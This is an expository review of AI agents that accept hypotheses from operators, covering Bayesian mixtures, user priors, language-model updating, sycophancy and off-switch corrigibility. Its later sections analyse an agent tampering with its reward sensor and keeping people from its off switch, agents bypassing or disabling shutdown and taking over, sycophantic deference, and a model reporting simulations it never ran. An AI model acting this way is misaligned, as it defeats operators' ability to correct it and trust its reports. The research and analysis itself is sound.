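The pump agent has an advantage over Asher and Hunter's learner because it can take readings from the tank. It could keep a separate mixture that excludes everything the operator has supplied, and score each of the operator's models against that mixture on data from the hours after the model arrived. Supplying the same model again would not improve its score.

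Asher and Hunter also warn that sources with an answer to every doubt can defeat even a learner that applies higher-level checks to them. An operator might explain each failed forecast by adding an exception to the model. Under the abstention rule, the revised model gets no credit for explaining the failure, and the agent should still count the failure against the operator.

This separation is incomplete because the operator's models also influence what the agent does. An agent that obeys the warning about high speed will not see the motor burn out. If it counted that as a success for the warning, its trust would grow with every hour it obeyed. It should leave the warning unscored until it observes something that tests the warning.

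### Safeguards from Bayesian optimisation

Researchers in Bayesian optimisation have proved limits on the harm that bad human input can do. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a process when each trial takes a lot of time or money. A statistical model predicts the result of every possible setting and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and a rule uses both to choose the next trial. Unlike an action in reinforcement learning, a trial does not change the situation for the next one.

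In *BO-Muse* (Gupta, Shilton and colleagues, 2023), a human and a program each choose one experiment per round and share the results. Even if the human deliberately chooses badly, the program still runs its own experiments and can only gain from the extra data. Its guarantee therefore has the same order of growth as the standard method's, though each round requires two experiments instead of one.

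The guarantee requires that the program's model can represent the function the program is trying to maximise, which is a form of the realizability assumption. The guarantee also measures regret by the better of the two experiments in each round, so a human experiment that burns out a motor adds nothing to the team's regret.

An operator's hypothesis is closer to the user input in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Fehring, Wever and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, DynaBO, tunes the settings of machine-learning programs and lets users say at any time where they think the best settings lie. Users provide a prior over settings without predicting how well any of them will perform.

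DynaBO multiplies the usual score of each setting by a factor based on the prior, and the factor's effect fades with time. In a run of 100 trials, it multiplies the score of a setting with a prior value of 0.5 by 0.001 after one trial, 0.5 after ten and 0.93 after a hundred. When there are several priors, DynaBO adds up their factors, so that one user's low prior can't rule out a region that another user favours. But thirty copies of the same prior would count thirty times, at least until their effect faded.

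Fehring and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many trials, DynaBO's best setting is as good as the one the standard method finds without priors. The proof requires that there be finitely many priors, that none give any setting a value of zero, and that the influence of each fade. It also assumes a particular rule for choosing trials and a function that fits the statistical model. The proof doesn't limit how many trials a misleading prior can waste.

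In practice, DynaBO also screens each prior on arrival. It samples settings from the region the user favours and from the area around the best setting found so far, then uses its statistical model to estimate how promising each group is. It rejects the prior if the user's region looks worse by more than a threshold. This check again judges the user by the agent's own estimates. However, Fehring and colleagues recommend using an optimistic estimate, which favours settings where the model's predictions are uncertain. DynaBO then rejects a prior mainly when the data already collected suggest that the user's region is poor. Fehring and colleagues also suggest showing the rejection as a warning that the user can overrule.

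Fehring and colleagues tested DynaBO with artificial priors and no human users. The screening helped against deceptive priors on every task except one, where it often failed to detect them. On two other tasks, it rejected helpful priors at first. The main experiments used random forests as the statistical model, which the theorem doesn't cover. In those experiments, DynaBO recovered from deceptive priors only with the screening switched on.

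The ln N limit on the pump agent's regret is stronger because it holds at every hour, but it covers only predictions. In DynaBO, new data replace the prior as it fades. Fading would be risky for an agent that relies on untested warnings, because a warning that the agent obeys would fade without any data to replace it.

### Evidence from people

Gupta and colleagues also tested BO-Muse with eight researchers, who tuned two machine-learning programs. Four worked with BO-Muse and four worked alone, and each had 30 rounds after three random starting points. Those with BO-Muse got better results, but groups of four are too small to show how large the advantage is.

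In a separate demonstration, an expert designed a shield to protect spacecraft from debris. The expert appeared to ignore the program's suggestions for the first eight rounds, then began to build on them and arrived at an unusual design with a polymer outer layer on a metal backing.

A team can also do better than either of its members. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, had 52 people play a game with six slot machines whose payouts they had to discover in 30 pulls. On each pull, the player chose a machine, saw a program's suggestion and could then change the choice. Here the program advises and the human decides, which reverses the roles in the pump example.

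Regret in this game is the shortfall in reward compared with always playing the best machine. People playing alone had an average regret of 23. The best of the four programs had a regret of 22 on its own, and its teams with people were the only ones that did better than both the person and the program alone. The second-best program had a regret of 23 on its own, but its teams did about six points worse than the best program's teams. A third program had a regret of 36 on its own, yet its teams did about as well as the second-best program's.

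Players switched to the program's suggestion only about once in 30 pulls, but the suggestions influenced which machines they chose later. When players rated how far they trusted each program, the second-best and third-best programs got the same average rating, 4.2, although the second-best played much better alone.

These participants rated cells, chose experiments or picked slot machines, but none proposed a hypothesis, so the results don't show how often an expert's new model would be right. Gupta and colleagues do cite evidence that experts tend to stay close to what already works. Fehring and colleagues suspect that real users' priors, like some of their artificial ones, would favour settings similar to the best found so far. An operator with this habit could propose many near-copies of existing models without meaning to mislead anyone.

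The studies also didn't test whether an operator can interpret an agent's weights. If the pump agent reports 75% belief in a success rate of about 0.8, the operator can't tell whether that figure comes from the tank readings or from thirty copies of a model. To find out, the operator would need to see each model's weight when it was added and how well it has predicted since.

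## Language-model agents that receive a hypothesis as text

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and everything it writes depends on its *context*, the text it has received and written so far. Unlike an agent such as DynamicHedgeAIXI, it keeps no list of models and their weights for an operator to look up. Developers train it to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to reward it for giving answers that people prefer or for completing tasks. It can work as an agent if it has access to tools, such as a command that switches pumps. To add a hypothesis during a task, the operator types a sentence such as "The left valve sticks in cold weather", which becomes part of the context.

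An operator who types a hypothesis as a sentence doesn't have to choose probabilities or predicates first. But because nobody sets the hypothesis's entry weight, the operator can only infer the sentence's influence from what the agent does next. Suppose the agent gives the next hour a 0.5 chance of being good, the operator types that the true rate is 0.8, and the agent's estimate rises to 0.65. A mixture that gave half its weight to the new model would make the same change, as would an agent that thought the operator was exaggerating and settled permanently on 0.65. The two would respond differently to the next twenty hours, but the operator can't distinguish them from a single answer.

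### How closely the updates follow Bayes' rule

Researchers can ask a language model for its probabilities and compare them with the correct ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether the answers followed consistency rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. An operator who wants to know what an agent believes should therefore ask in the conversation where the agent is working.

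They then tested updating in ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. Each model received the prior, the formulas for every experiment and the results so far, and had to give the probability of each class. Five models answered without first writing out their reasoning, and all did badly. After several experiments, the probability they gave to the true class was on average more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning switched on, the three newest models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent.

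A harder version of the test had no exact formula, so the model needed to run simulations. Without a way to run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model, so this result probably understates what current ones can do. But the test supplied the prior and the likelihoods, which operators usually leave out of their sentences.

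Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions about animals, adding new candidates as the game went on. The model judged each new animal against every answer so far, giving old evidence full weight. This is fairly safe for animals because whether a penguin swims doesn't depend on the earlier answers. It is less safe for an operator's theory about a pump, which is easier to adjust to fit the log.

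In older measurements, language models updated too little on evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the shift in a model's odds with the shift implied by the model's own likelihoods. In the models it lists, the actual shift in log odds was roughly 30% to 48% of the expected one, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by two or three. Larger models did better, but the largest had about 15 billion parameters, none had any training beyond predicting text, and developers have since replaced all of them.

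*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked models' beliefs in games with hidden information and found that their updates were roughly Bayesian in the early rounds but became less so as play continued. If an operator types a hypothesis late in a long task, the agent may therefore update on it less well than these short tests suggest.

### Sycophancy as excess weight

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the valve sticking, and the operator is four times as likely to blame the valve if it sticks as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then raises the probability to 0.31. An agent that jumps to 0.8 has treated that ratio as 36 instead of four. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to go along with its user, and here it means giving the user's hypothesis more weight than the evidence warrants.

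Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy comes mainly from how models weigh claims, and less from seeking approval. They gave multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence that endorsed a tempting wrong answer and varied its source. Models switched to the wrong answer more often when the user endorsed it than when an unnamed third party did, and far more often when the source was an expert or reference work. It made little difference whether the prompt said that the user or only a private grader would read the answer.

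In a further comparison, half of the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and for these the added claim was correct.

| Model | Adopts the user's claim | Adopts a reliable source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the reliable sources, even when they were right. The gap between the two kinds of source was 6 points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5. An operator with good evidence might do better with Sonnet 5, while one who is guessing would be safer with Opus 5.

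Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. Shapira and colleagues also took two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and set to zero the 1,000 neural-network weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The experiments used quiz questions, so they don't show how a model would treat a claim that it could test by acting.

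Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the effect of including an opinion in a prompt from the effect of attributing that opinion to the user. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, using three versions of the same prompt. The first contained no opinion, the second said that a named person expected the outcome, and the third replaced the name with "I". The table shows the typical factor by which the model's odds were multiplied between the first and second versions, and between the second and third.

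| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Making it the user's | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, retrained | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

These are small or superseded models. The retraining used 600 of Llama's own answers that agreed best with Bayes' rule. It removed most of the extra weight the model gave to the user, but the model then gave much more weight to third parties.

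Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the one Bayes' rule would give, using the model's own prior and likelihoods. Sycophancy increased this error in models that already updated too much and reduced it in models that updated too little. The calculation treats the user's opinion as no evidence. The opinion of an engineer who has run the pump for twenty years should change the agent's answer, but this measure would count that change as an error.

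An agent that defers too much can also mislead the operator. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a Bayesian user becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth if an assistant picks its data to match the user's current hypothesis. In the paper's tests, unmodified language models suppressed discovery about as much as models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. For example, the pump's operator might ask for evidence that the valve sticks and get a list of the bad cold hours without the good ones.

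### Letting earlier findings set the prior

What the agent has already found affects how plausible a new hypothesis is. If the left valve sticks in the cold, an identical right valve probably does too. An entry weight of 1/N does not reflect this connection, but a language model can detect it from the wording.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a system neglects such connections. It starts from AutoDiscovery, a program that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by running code, and looks for surprises.

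1. It asks a language model several times how likely a hypothesis is, on a five-point scale from "definitely false" (0) to "definitely true" (1), and averages the answers.
2. It runs the test.
3. It shows the model the result and asks again.
4. If the average has moved by at least 0.3, the hypothesis counts as a surprise, and the search continues in that direction.

AutoDiscovery asked for each prior without taking the results of earlier tests into account. After finding a fault in the left valve, for example, it could still count the same fault in the right valve as surprising and receive a second reward for much the same discovery.

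Agarwal and colleagues asked experts in neuroscience and social science to judge 50 hypotheses per domain, and showed them the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results for each one. The experts changed their prior in 48% of cases in neuroscience and 52% in social science. AutoDiscovery had counted 44 of the neuroscience hypotheses and 32 of the social science ones as surprising. The experts thought earlier findings were informative about 13 of the 44 and 8 of the 32, so these may not have been real surprises. The numbers are small, and the paper's appendix on the study contains only "TBA", so readers can't check how many experts took part or how far they agreed.

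The proposed fix is to put earlier findings into the context before asking the model for its prior. The experiments used GPT-5 mini, an older model, and 200 hypotheses per run. Without earlier findings, a run produced about 85 surprises. Adding the 25 most similar findings reduced this by 32, while adding all of them reduced it by 28 and cost far more. The 25 findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, because some findings pushed the prior in the wrong direction.

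Better priors improved the search only when Agarwal and colleagues also made the program skip hypotheses whose prior shifted a lot in light of earlier findings, prefer unfamiliar topics and remove duplicates. Together, these changes produced about 31% more surprises by the stricter count. The researchers warn that the method may suppress hypotheses that deserve a second look when evidence conflicts. The same filter could block an old idea that an operator resubmits with a better argument.

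All the hypotheses in this study came from a program, but the idea applies equally to hypotheses from an operator. The agent would have to avoid counting evidence twice. If ten bad hours led it to expect a sticking valve, it can't also use those hours to confirm an operator's claim that the valve is sticking. AutoDiscovery simply prompts the model to trust earlier evidence when it is relevant and its own knowledge when that is more convincing, so the model decides how much each counts.

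### Correcting a language model's knowledge from outside

A language model may keep a false belief even after its plans fail. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, found that a model told about its failures often repeated the same errors. Their agent, XENON, therefore stores its knowledge in a record outside the model, which an ordinary program corrects. The initial knowledge comes from a language model, and no human supplies hypotheses.

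In the video game Minecraft, a player needs certain items to make others. To make an iron nugget, for example, the player needs an iron ingot, which only the action "smelt" produces. XENON asks the language model what each item requires and stores the answers as a graph. It then tries to obtain the items, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded.

A failure could mean that the agent chose the wrong action or that the graph lists the wrong ingredients. XENON counts the successes and failures of the three possible actions for each item, and rules out an action once its failures exceed its successes by a set margin. If all three actions are ruled out, XENON treats the ingredients as wrong. With a margin of two, this takes six failures for an item that the agent has never obtained. XENON then replaces the ingredients with those of similar items that it has obtained, and starts testing the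 actions again.

If XENON still can't obtain an item after many revisions, it treats the item as probably made up by the language model and removes it from the requirements of other items. When XENON obtains an item, it replaces the predicted ingredients with the ones it actually used. Lee and colleagues report that XENON, with a language model of 7 billion parameters, outperformed earlier agents that used much larger models.

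An operator's claims could go into the same graph and be tested the same way. The agent could then reject a claim that its experience contradicted, without relying on the language model to correct it. But XENON rejects claims when its counts cross set thresholds, which is a cruder test than log loss because it doesn't give a probability that a claim is true. The graph is also limited to claims about what an item requires, so an operator couldn't add one such as "the left valve sticks in cold weather."

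### Research assistants that take a scientist's hypotheses

Some AI research assistants accept hypotheses from people during a run. Google's Co-Scientist uses several cooperating agents, built on the Gemini language model, to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), a scientist can refine the research goal at any time, comment on the system's hypotheses and add their own. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) works in rounds. In its "hypothesis-steering" mode, a scientist edits and selects hypotheses before the agents investigate them. The system clears the conversation after each round and keeps only its accumulated memory, so how much a scientist's idea influences later rounds depends on what that memory contains.

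Tests of such systems usually evaluate what the system and the experts produce together. Researchers tested Co-Scientist's suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia on cells in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that a positive result shows only that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates that worked under those conditions. The result can't show how much the experts' own ideas contributed.

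*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) reports separate figures for human and AI contributions to a program that ranks search results. Changes designed by people improved the ranking by 0.118%, and later changes generated by the AI system added 0.083%. The comparison is not fair because the AI system started from a version that people had already improved, when the easiest gains may have been gone. The human scientist also redirected the AI system during its phase, based on "intuition and taste", so part of the 0.083% may be due to the human.

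A cleaner way to measure the human contribution is to run the same system with and without it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) does this for research on a four-legged robot. Its system refers every decision about the direction of research to a program that stores one researcher's preferences, and the experiment compares runs with and without that program. According to the paper, the system includes the program because research agents left alone tend to keep making small refinements to their current best design. But an operator's new hypothesis would be an idea they have only just had, which stored preferences can't supply.

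### What text gains over a mixture, and what it loses

Text can express hypotheses that an explicit mixture does not include. If an operator types that grit is getting into the inlet, a language model can immediately connect this with filters, storms and worn bearings. The barley-growing agent needed a new variable, a table of probabilities and a search for causes before it could use its neighbour's remark about fungus.

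The agent loses the mixture's guarantees in exchange. No limit like the mixture's ln N is known for a hypothesis added as a sentence in a language model's context. The new sentence can also change any of the model's other beliefs, including the odds between its old hypotheses, which adding a hypothesis to a mixture would not change.

The operator's wording can also affect how much weight a model gives a claim. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a lookup tool's answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's own output. An operator could therefore gain influence by adding "according to the manual", whether or not the manual supports the claim. Adding those words would make no difference under the abstention rule.

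A hybrid can recover some of the guarantees by using the language model only to translate the operator's hypothesis into a program. For example, when the operator types that the valve sticks in the cold, the language model writes a short program that fills in the missing temperature and success rates. The program then enters an ordinary mixture. Atwell and colleagues mention similar earlier work by Ellis, in which language models propose hypotheses, and a prior and likelihood determine their weights. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that current models can also write the code that computes the weights. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs, so that the agent stays consistent between conversations and people can inspect it.

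The language model may still translate the operator's sentence badly, but it can write several versions. Suppose it writes three programs, with different temperatures and rates, for an agent that already has ten equally weighted models. If the three split one entry weight of 1/11 equally, each starts at 1/33, and the agent's excess loss against the best of them is at most ln 33, or about 3.5, as long as nobody adds another model. This limit is relative to the programs, not to what the operator meant. If the valve sticks only when it is both cold and damp, and none of the programs includes dampness, all three may predict badly even though the operator was largely right.

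## Correcting a wrong hypothesis and correcting the agent

An operator may find out that a hypothesis was wrong from the start, or that one the agent gave up on has become right again. An agent may also have accurate models but use them to do something nobody wants. Better models won't fix that problem and can make it worse.

### Taking a hypothesis back

Suppose the pump's operator read 0.8 off the data sheet for a different pump, and now tells the agent to delete the 0.8 model. The odds between the two original models stay the same, because the agent only multiplied each model's weight by the probabilities that model gave. Once the agent rescales its beliefs to add up to 1, they are what they would have been if it had collected the same readings and the operator had said nothing, and it is again almost certain of the 0.5 model.

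If the true rate is 0.5, the readings would soon have had nearly the same effect as withdrawing the 0.8 model. With the main pump running, the agent's belief in that model would fall from one third to 1% in about 17 hours. Withdrawal matters more for a warning that the agent obeys and therefore never tests. But once the operator deletes the warning about high speed, all ten remaining models favour high speed, and the agent uses it in the next hour. An operator who has only become less sure of the warning would do better to replace it with one that predicts a smaller chance of damage.

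Deleting a bad model doesn't undo all of its effects. Under the abstention rule, a new model's entry weight depends on the agent's own past loss, which is affected by any bad model the agent held at the time. Suppose a fourth model joins the two original models and the bad one, entering with a quarter of the belief. If the bad model held 90% of the belief just before, then deleting it raises the fourth model's share to 77%. If the bad model held almost nothing, the share stays at 25%. Had the bad model never been there, the fourth model would have entered at 33%. The agent can correct the share by replaying its log without the deleted model, provided it has stored every model's predictions for every hour.

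The readings that the agent collected under the bad model also stay in the log. They are accurate, but the bad model influenced which ones the agent collected. Suppose the operator had wrongly claimed that the main pump always fails below 5 °C, so the agent ran it only in warm hours and recorded fourteen good hours out of fifteen. A model that ignores temperature would estimate the pump's success rate at 0.91 for all hours. If the log also included five cold hours, two of them good, the estimate would be 0.79. Deleting the operator's claim doesn't change the counts in the model that ignores temperature, so the agent has to run the pump in the cold to correct the estimate.

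A language-model agent has a similar problem. Deleting the operator's sentence from the context leaves everything the agent wrote after reading it.

### Bringing an old hypothesis back

Suppose the main pump's success rate is 0.8 in mild weather and 0.5 during a long cold spell, and the agent has one model for each rate. In the cold, the 0.8 model falls behind the 0.5 model by 0.22 nats an hour. If the two start level, the gap reaches 50 nats after 224 hours, or a little over nine days. When mild weather returns, the gap closes by only 0.19 nats an hour, so catching up takes about 260 hours on the main pump.

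GrowingMarkovHedge, Mourtada and Maillard's algorithm for such returns, shortens the wait by keeping a little belief in every incumbent. After each hour's usual update, the agent multiplies every belief by 1 − α, for a small α, and divides the α it removed among all the models in proportion to their prior weights. With N equally weighted models, no belief can fall below α/N. If α is 0.002 and there are two such models, the floor is 0.001, and the 0.8 model needs about 36 hours to climb back to one half.

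The extra step makes the agent behave like a Bayesian who thinks that, every hour, there is a probability α that the true model is replaced by one drawn at random from the class.

The floor makes the agent somewhat less accurate while nothing changes. Each hour without a switch adds ln(1/(1 − α)) to the regret limit, here 0.002 nats, or 17.5 nats over a year. Each return to an old model adds ln N + ln(1/α), here 6.9 nats. Without the floor, the slow recovery after the cold spell adds about 50 nats, so the floor is worthwhile if at least one such return happens in a year.

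If the operator can't say in advance how often conditions will change, the agent can set α to 1/t in hour t. The hours without a switch then add at most 9.1 nats over the first year. By the end of that year, the floor has fallen to 0.00006, and a return takes about 51 hours.

These figures assume that the agent keeps the main pump running. But an agent that believes the 0.5 model prefers the backup, and both models make the same predictions about the backup, so running it doesn't show which model is right. Without a floor, the agent would never return to the main pump. With α fixed at 0.002, its beliefs drift slowly towards equality while the backup runs. After about 550 hours, its belief in the 0.8 model reaches one third, at which point the agent rates the two pumps equally and can try the main one again.

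The same drift raises the agent's belief in models that the evidence has refuted, so an operator who knows that a model is false should delete it. An operator who notices that the weather has changed can also submit the 0.8 model again, which works faster than relying on the floor. If the model enters with a quarter of the belief, it reaches one half in about six hours.

### Accurate models in pursuit of the wrong reward

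So far the operator has corrected the agent's beliefs. DynamicHedgeAIXI is uncertain about its environment, but Yang-Zhao and colleagues designed it to take the reward signal as given, so a better model of the environment makes it better at earning that reward.

Suppose the pump agent's reward comes from the level sensor, and the operator truthfully warns it that the sensor freezes at its last reading if someone briefly cuts the power. If the agent believes the warning, it can cut the power while the level is in band and collect a reward of 1 every hour from then on. It expects a total reward of 10 over the next ten hours instead of 8, and when the plan works, it becomes more confident in the operator's model. If the operator also truthfully warns that anyone who finds the sensor frozen will switch the agent off, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

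### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that aims to get its human operator as much value as possible but is unsure what the operator wants. The agent is considering an action worth some amount U to the operator. The operator knows whether U is positive, but the agent has only probabilities for U. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the operator either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

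Suppose the action is running the pump at high speed overnight. The agent thinks there is a 0.8 probability that this is worth 10 dollars to the operator, and a 0.2 probability that the noise makes it worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 dollars. If the agent waits, the operator allows the run when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 dollars. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone, even though it thinks the operator will probably approve.

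Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

But if the operator picks the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the agent waits only if e is below one third. If the agent is 99% sure that the run is worth 10, it waits only if e is below 2%. An agent that is certain of U defers only to a human who never errs. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

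The result also requires the agent to treat the operator's decision as evidence about U. If the agent instead assumes the operator is equally likely to stop it or not, whatever U is, waiting is worth only 2 and the agent acts without asking.

Designers could make an agent defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent performed best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its performance more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

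### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

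| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where approving earns −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it earns 2. The pair then earns 1 on average, but would earn 1.75 if the agent ran legacy code without asking and waited only with modern code. The best joint plan therefore has the agent sometimes bypass the switch, even though the human is perfectly rational and has the same goal as the agent.

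If the agent could tell the human which type of code it had, it could wait every time and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication, while it never lowers the best achievable payoff, can make the agent defer less often. Giving the human more information can also make the agent defer less often.

They also prove that the agent can always wait without loss if the human's observations include everything relevant in the agent's, and that it never needs to wait if its own observations include everything relevant in the human's. A pump operator who turns all of their knowledge into hypotheses therefore helps the agent predict, but may also remove one of its reasons to ask.

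### When the right goal is missing

Like its class of models, an agent's class of candidate goals may not include the true one. Suppose the pump agent considers only two possibilities, that the overnight run is worth 10 to the operator or that it is worth 2. Acting without asking is worth 6 on average. If the operator errs 1% of the time, waiting is worth 5.94, so the agent acts. When the operator tries to stop it, the agent treats the protest as a mistake and doesn't change its beliefs, because the protest had a probability of 1% under both candidates.

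Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses errors of this kind to challenge the off-switch result. In one of his examples, an action brings the human either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe alternative brings 1. Only the human knows which case applies. In 10% of games, a programming error reverses a sign in the agent's reward function, so the agent values the action at either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. This loses the human 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can win in the others. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it.

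If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can get 0.9 on average. That works until the agent finds a route on which the switch is out of reach. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't reliably stop it from taking that route. If the reward exactly equals what the agent would have received by carrying on, even a trivial advantage on the other route is enough to make the agent choose it.

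In another of Carey's examples, the agent lacks a concept. It follows human instructions for a while and takes over only if it could predict them accurately. But it can't distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, so it records the human as choosing the same action every time. Its predictions therefore appear perfect, and it takes over and performs the bad action indefinitely.

An operator who can add hypotheses has a partial remedy. In the pump example, the operator could add the hypothesis that the overnight run is worth −20. If the agent initially gives it a probability of one third, acting without asking is worth −2.67 and waiting is worth 3.89, so the agent waits. Under the new hypothesis, the operator stops the run with probability 0.99. If the operator does stop it, the agent's belief in the hypothesis rises to 98%.

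That remedy depends on software that reads the new candidate correctly. Carey's reversed sign would turn −20 into 20. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the agent's prior, reward function and list of actions contain serious errors. The agent would also have to have no incentive to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

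### Deference after the agent has learned everything

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a different objection. Suppose an agent considers two goals equally likely and expects a value of 5 from a plan that compromises between them. If it shuts down, the humans, who know the right goal but are less skilled, will achieve 6. Between these two options, the agent prefers to shut down. But it might have a third option, which is to avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 9. The uncertainty that made it defer then gives it a reason to keep running and collect data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

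Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach can answer that if the agent learns the right goal, the humans also get 9 and nobody loses anything. Arbital accepts this but objects that nobody knows how to write down a set of candidate goals that is sure to lead the agent to the right one. If the right goal is missing from the set, the agent studies the humans, settles on the least bad candidate and stops listening to them, while still expecting 9. Arbital's argument, like Carey's, is therefore strongest when designers want the off switch to protect them from their own mistakes.

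Another answer is that the evidence may never single out one goal, so some uncertainty will always remain. According to Arbital, however, the agent has no reason to ask anyone about uncertainty that no observation can reduce. It pursues the average of the remaining goals instead.

A better reason for lasting deference is that operators keep learning new facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that knows exactly what a human wants may still be unaware of a fact that makes its plan disastrous. An agent should defer to a pump operator who has just seen a crack in the casing, however well it understands the operator's wishes. But this reason supports deference only while the agent thinks the operator may know something it doesn't, so it doesn't apply to an agent that wrongly believes it has nothing left to learn.

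### Deference as a goal of its own

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an agent whose deference doesn't depend on uncertainty. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. From most to least important, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The agent scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. If the task score can range from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, the weight on waiting must exceed 10 plus the weight on truth plus half the weight on side effects, so that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval.

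An operator's new model changes what this agent expects from the task but not the score for waiting, so it can't make the agent less deferential. A missing model can still do harm, because the agent judges its effect on the switch by its own beliefs. If none of its models includes the fact that high speed overloads the circuit that powers the switch, the agent will propose high speed without counting the overload against the plan, and the operator may approve the plan, also unaware of the overload.

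Nayebi proves that the design works for a single decision and extends the guarantee, under very restrictive conditions, to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. The theorem multiplies the value of reward by a factor γ for each step of delay, and requires the safety margins to be larger than a limit on what the agent could gain later. If *a* is the weight on side effects, one of the margins is always below *a*. The limit is above 8*a* × γ/(1 − γ), because the weights on waiting, the switch and truth are all larger than *a*. That margin can exceed the limit only if γ is below 1/9, so a reward one hour away must count for less than a ninth of the same reward now. Raising the weights doesn't help, because it raises the limit too. The pump agent, which counts all ten hours equally, is far outside the guarantee.

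Nayebi also shows that an agent can defer and still do harm on average, since people may approve bad actions. No program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Whether an agent wants new hypotheses

DynamicHedgeAIXI plans as if its set of models will never change, so it assigns no value to receiving a new hypothesis from the operator. If calling the operator takes an hour, the agent won't call. It also has no incentive to prevent the operator from adding a hypothesis. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a similar limitation in Q-learning, a method that learns the values of actions by trial and error. Q-learning agents behave as if they will always act optimally in future, which ignores the possibility that someone will change their software.

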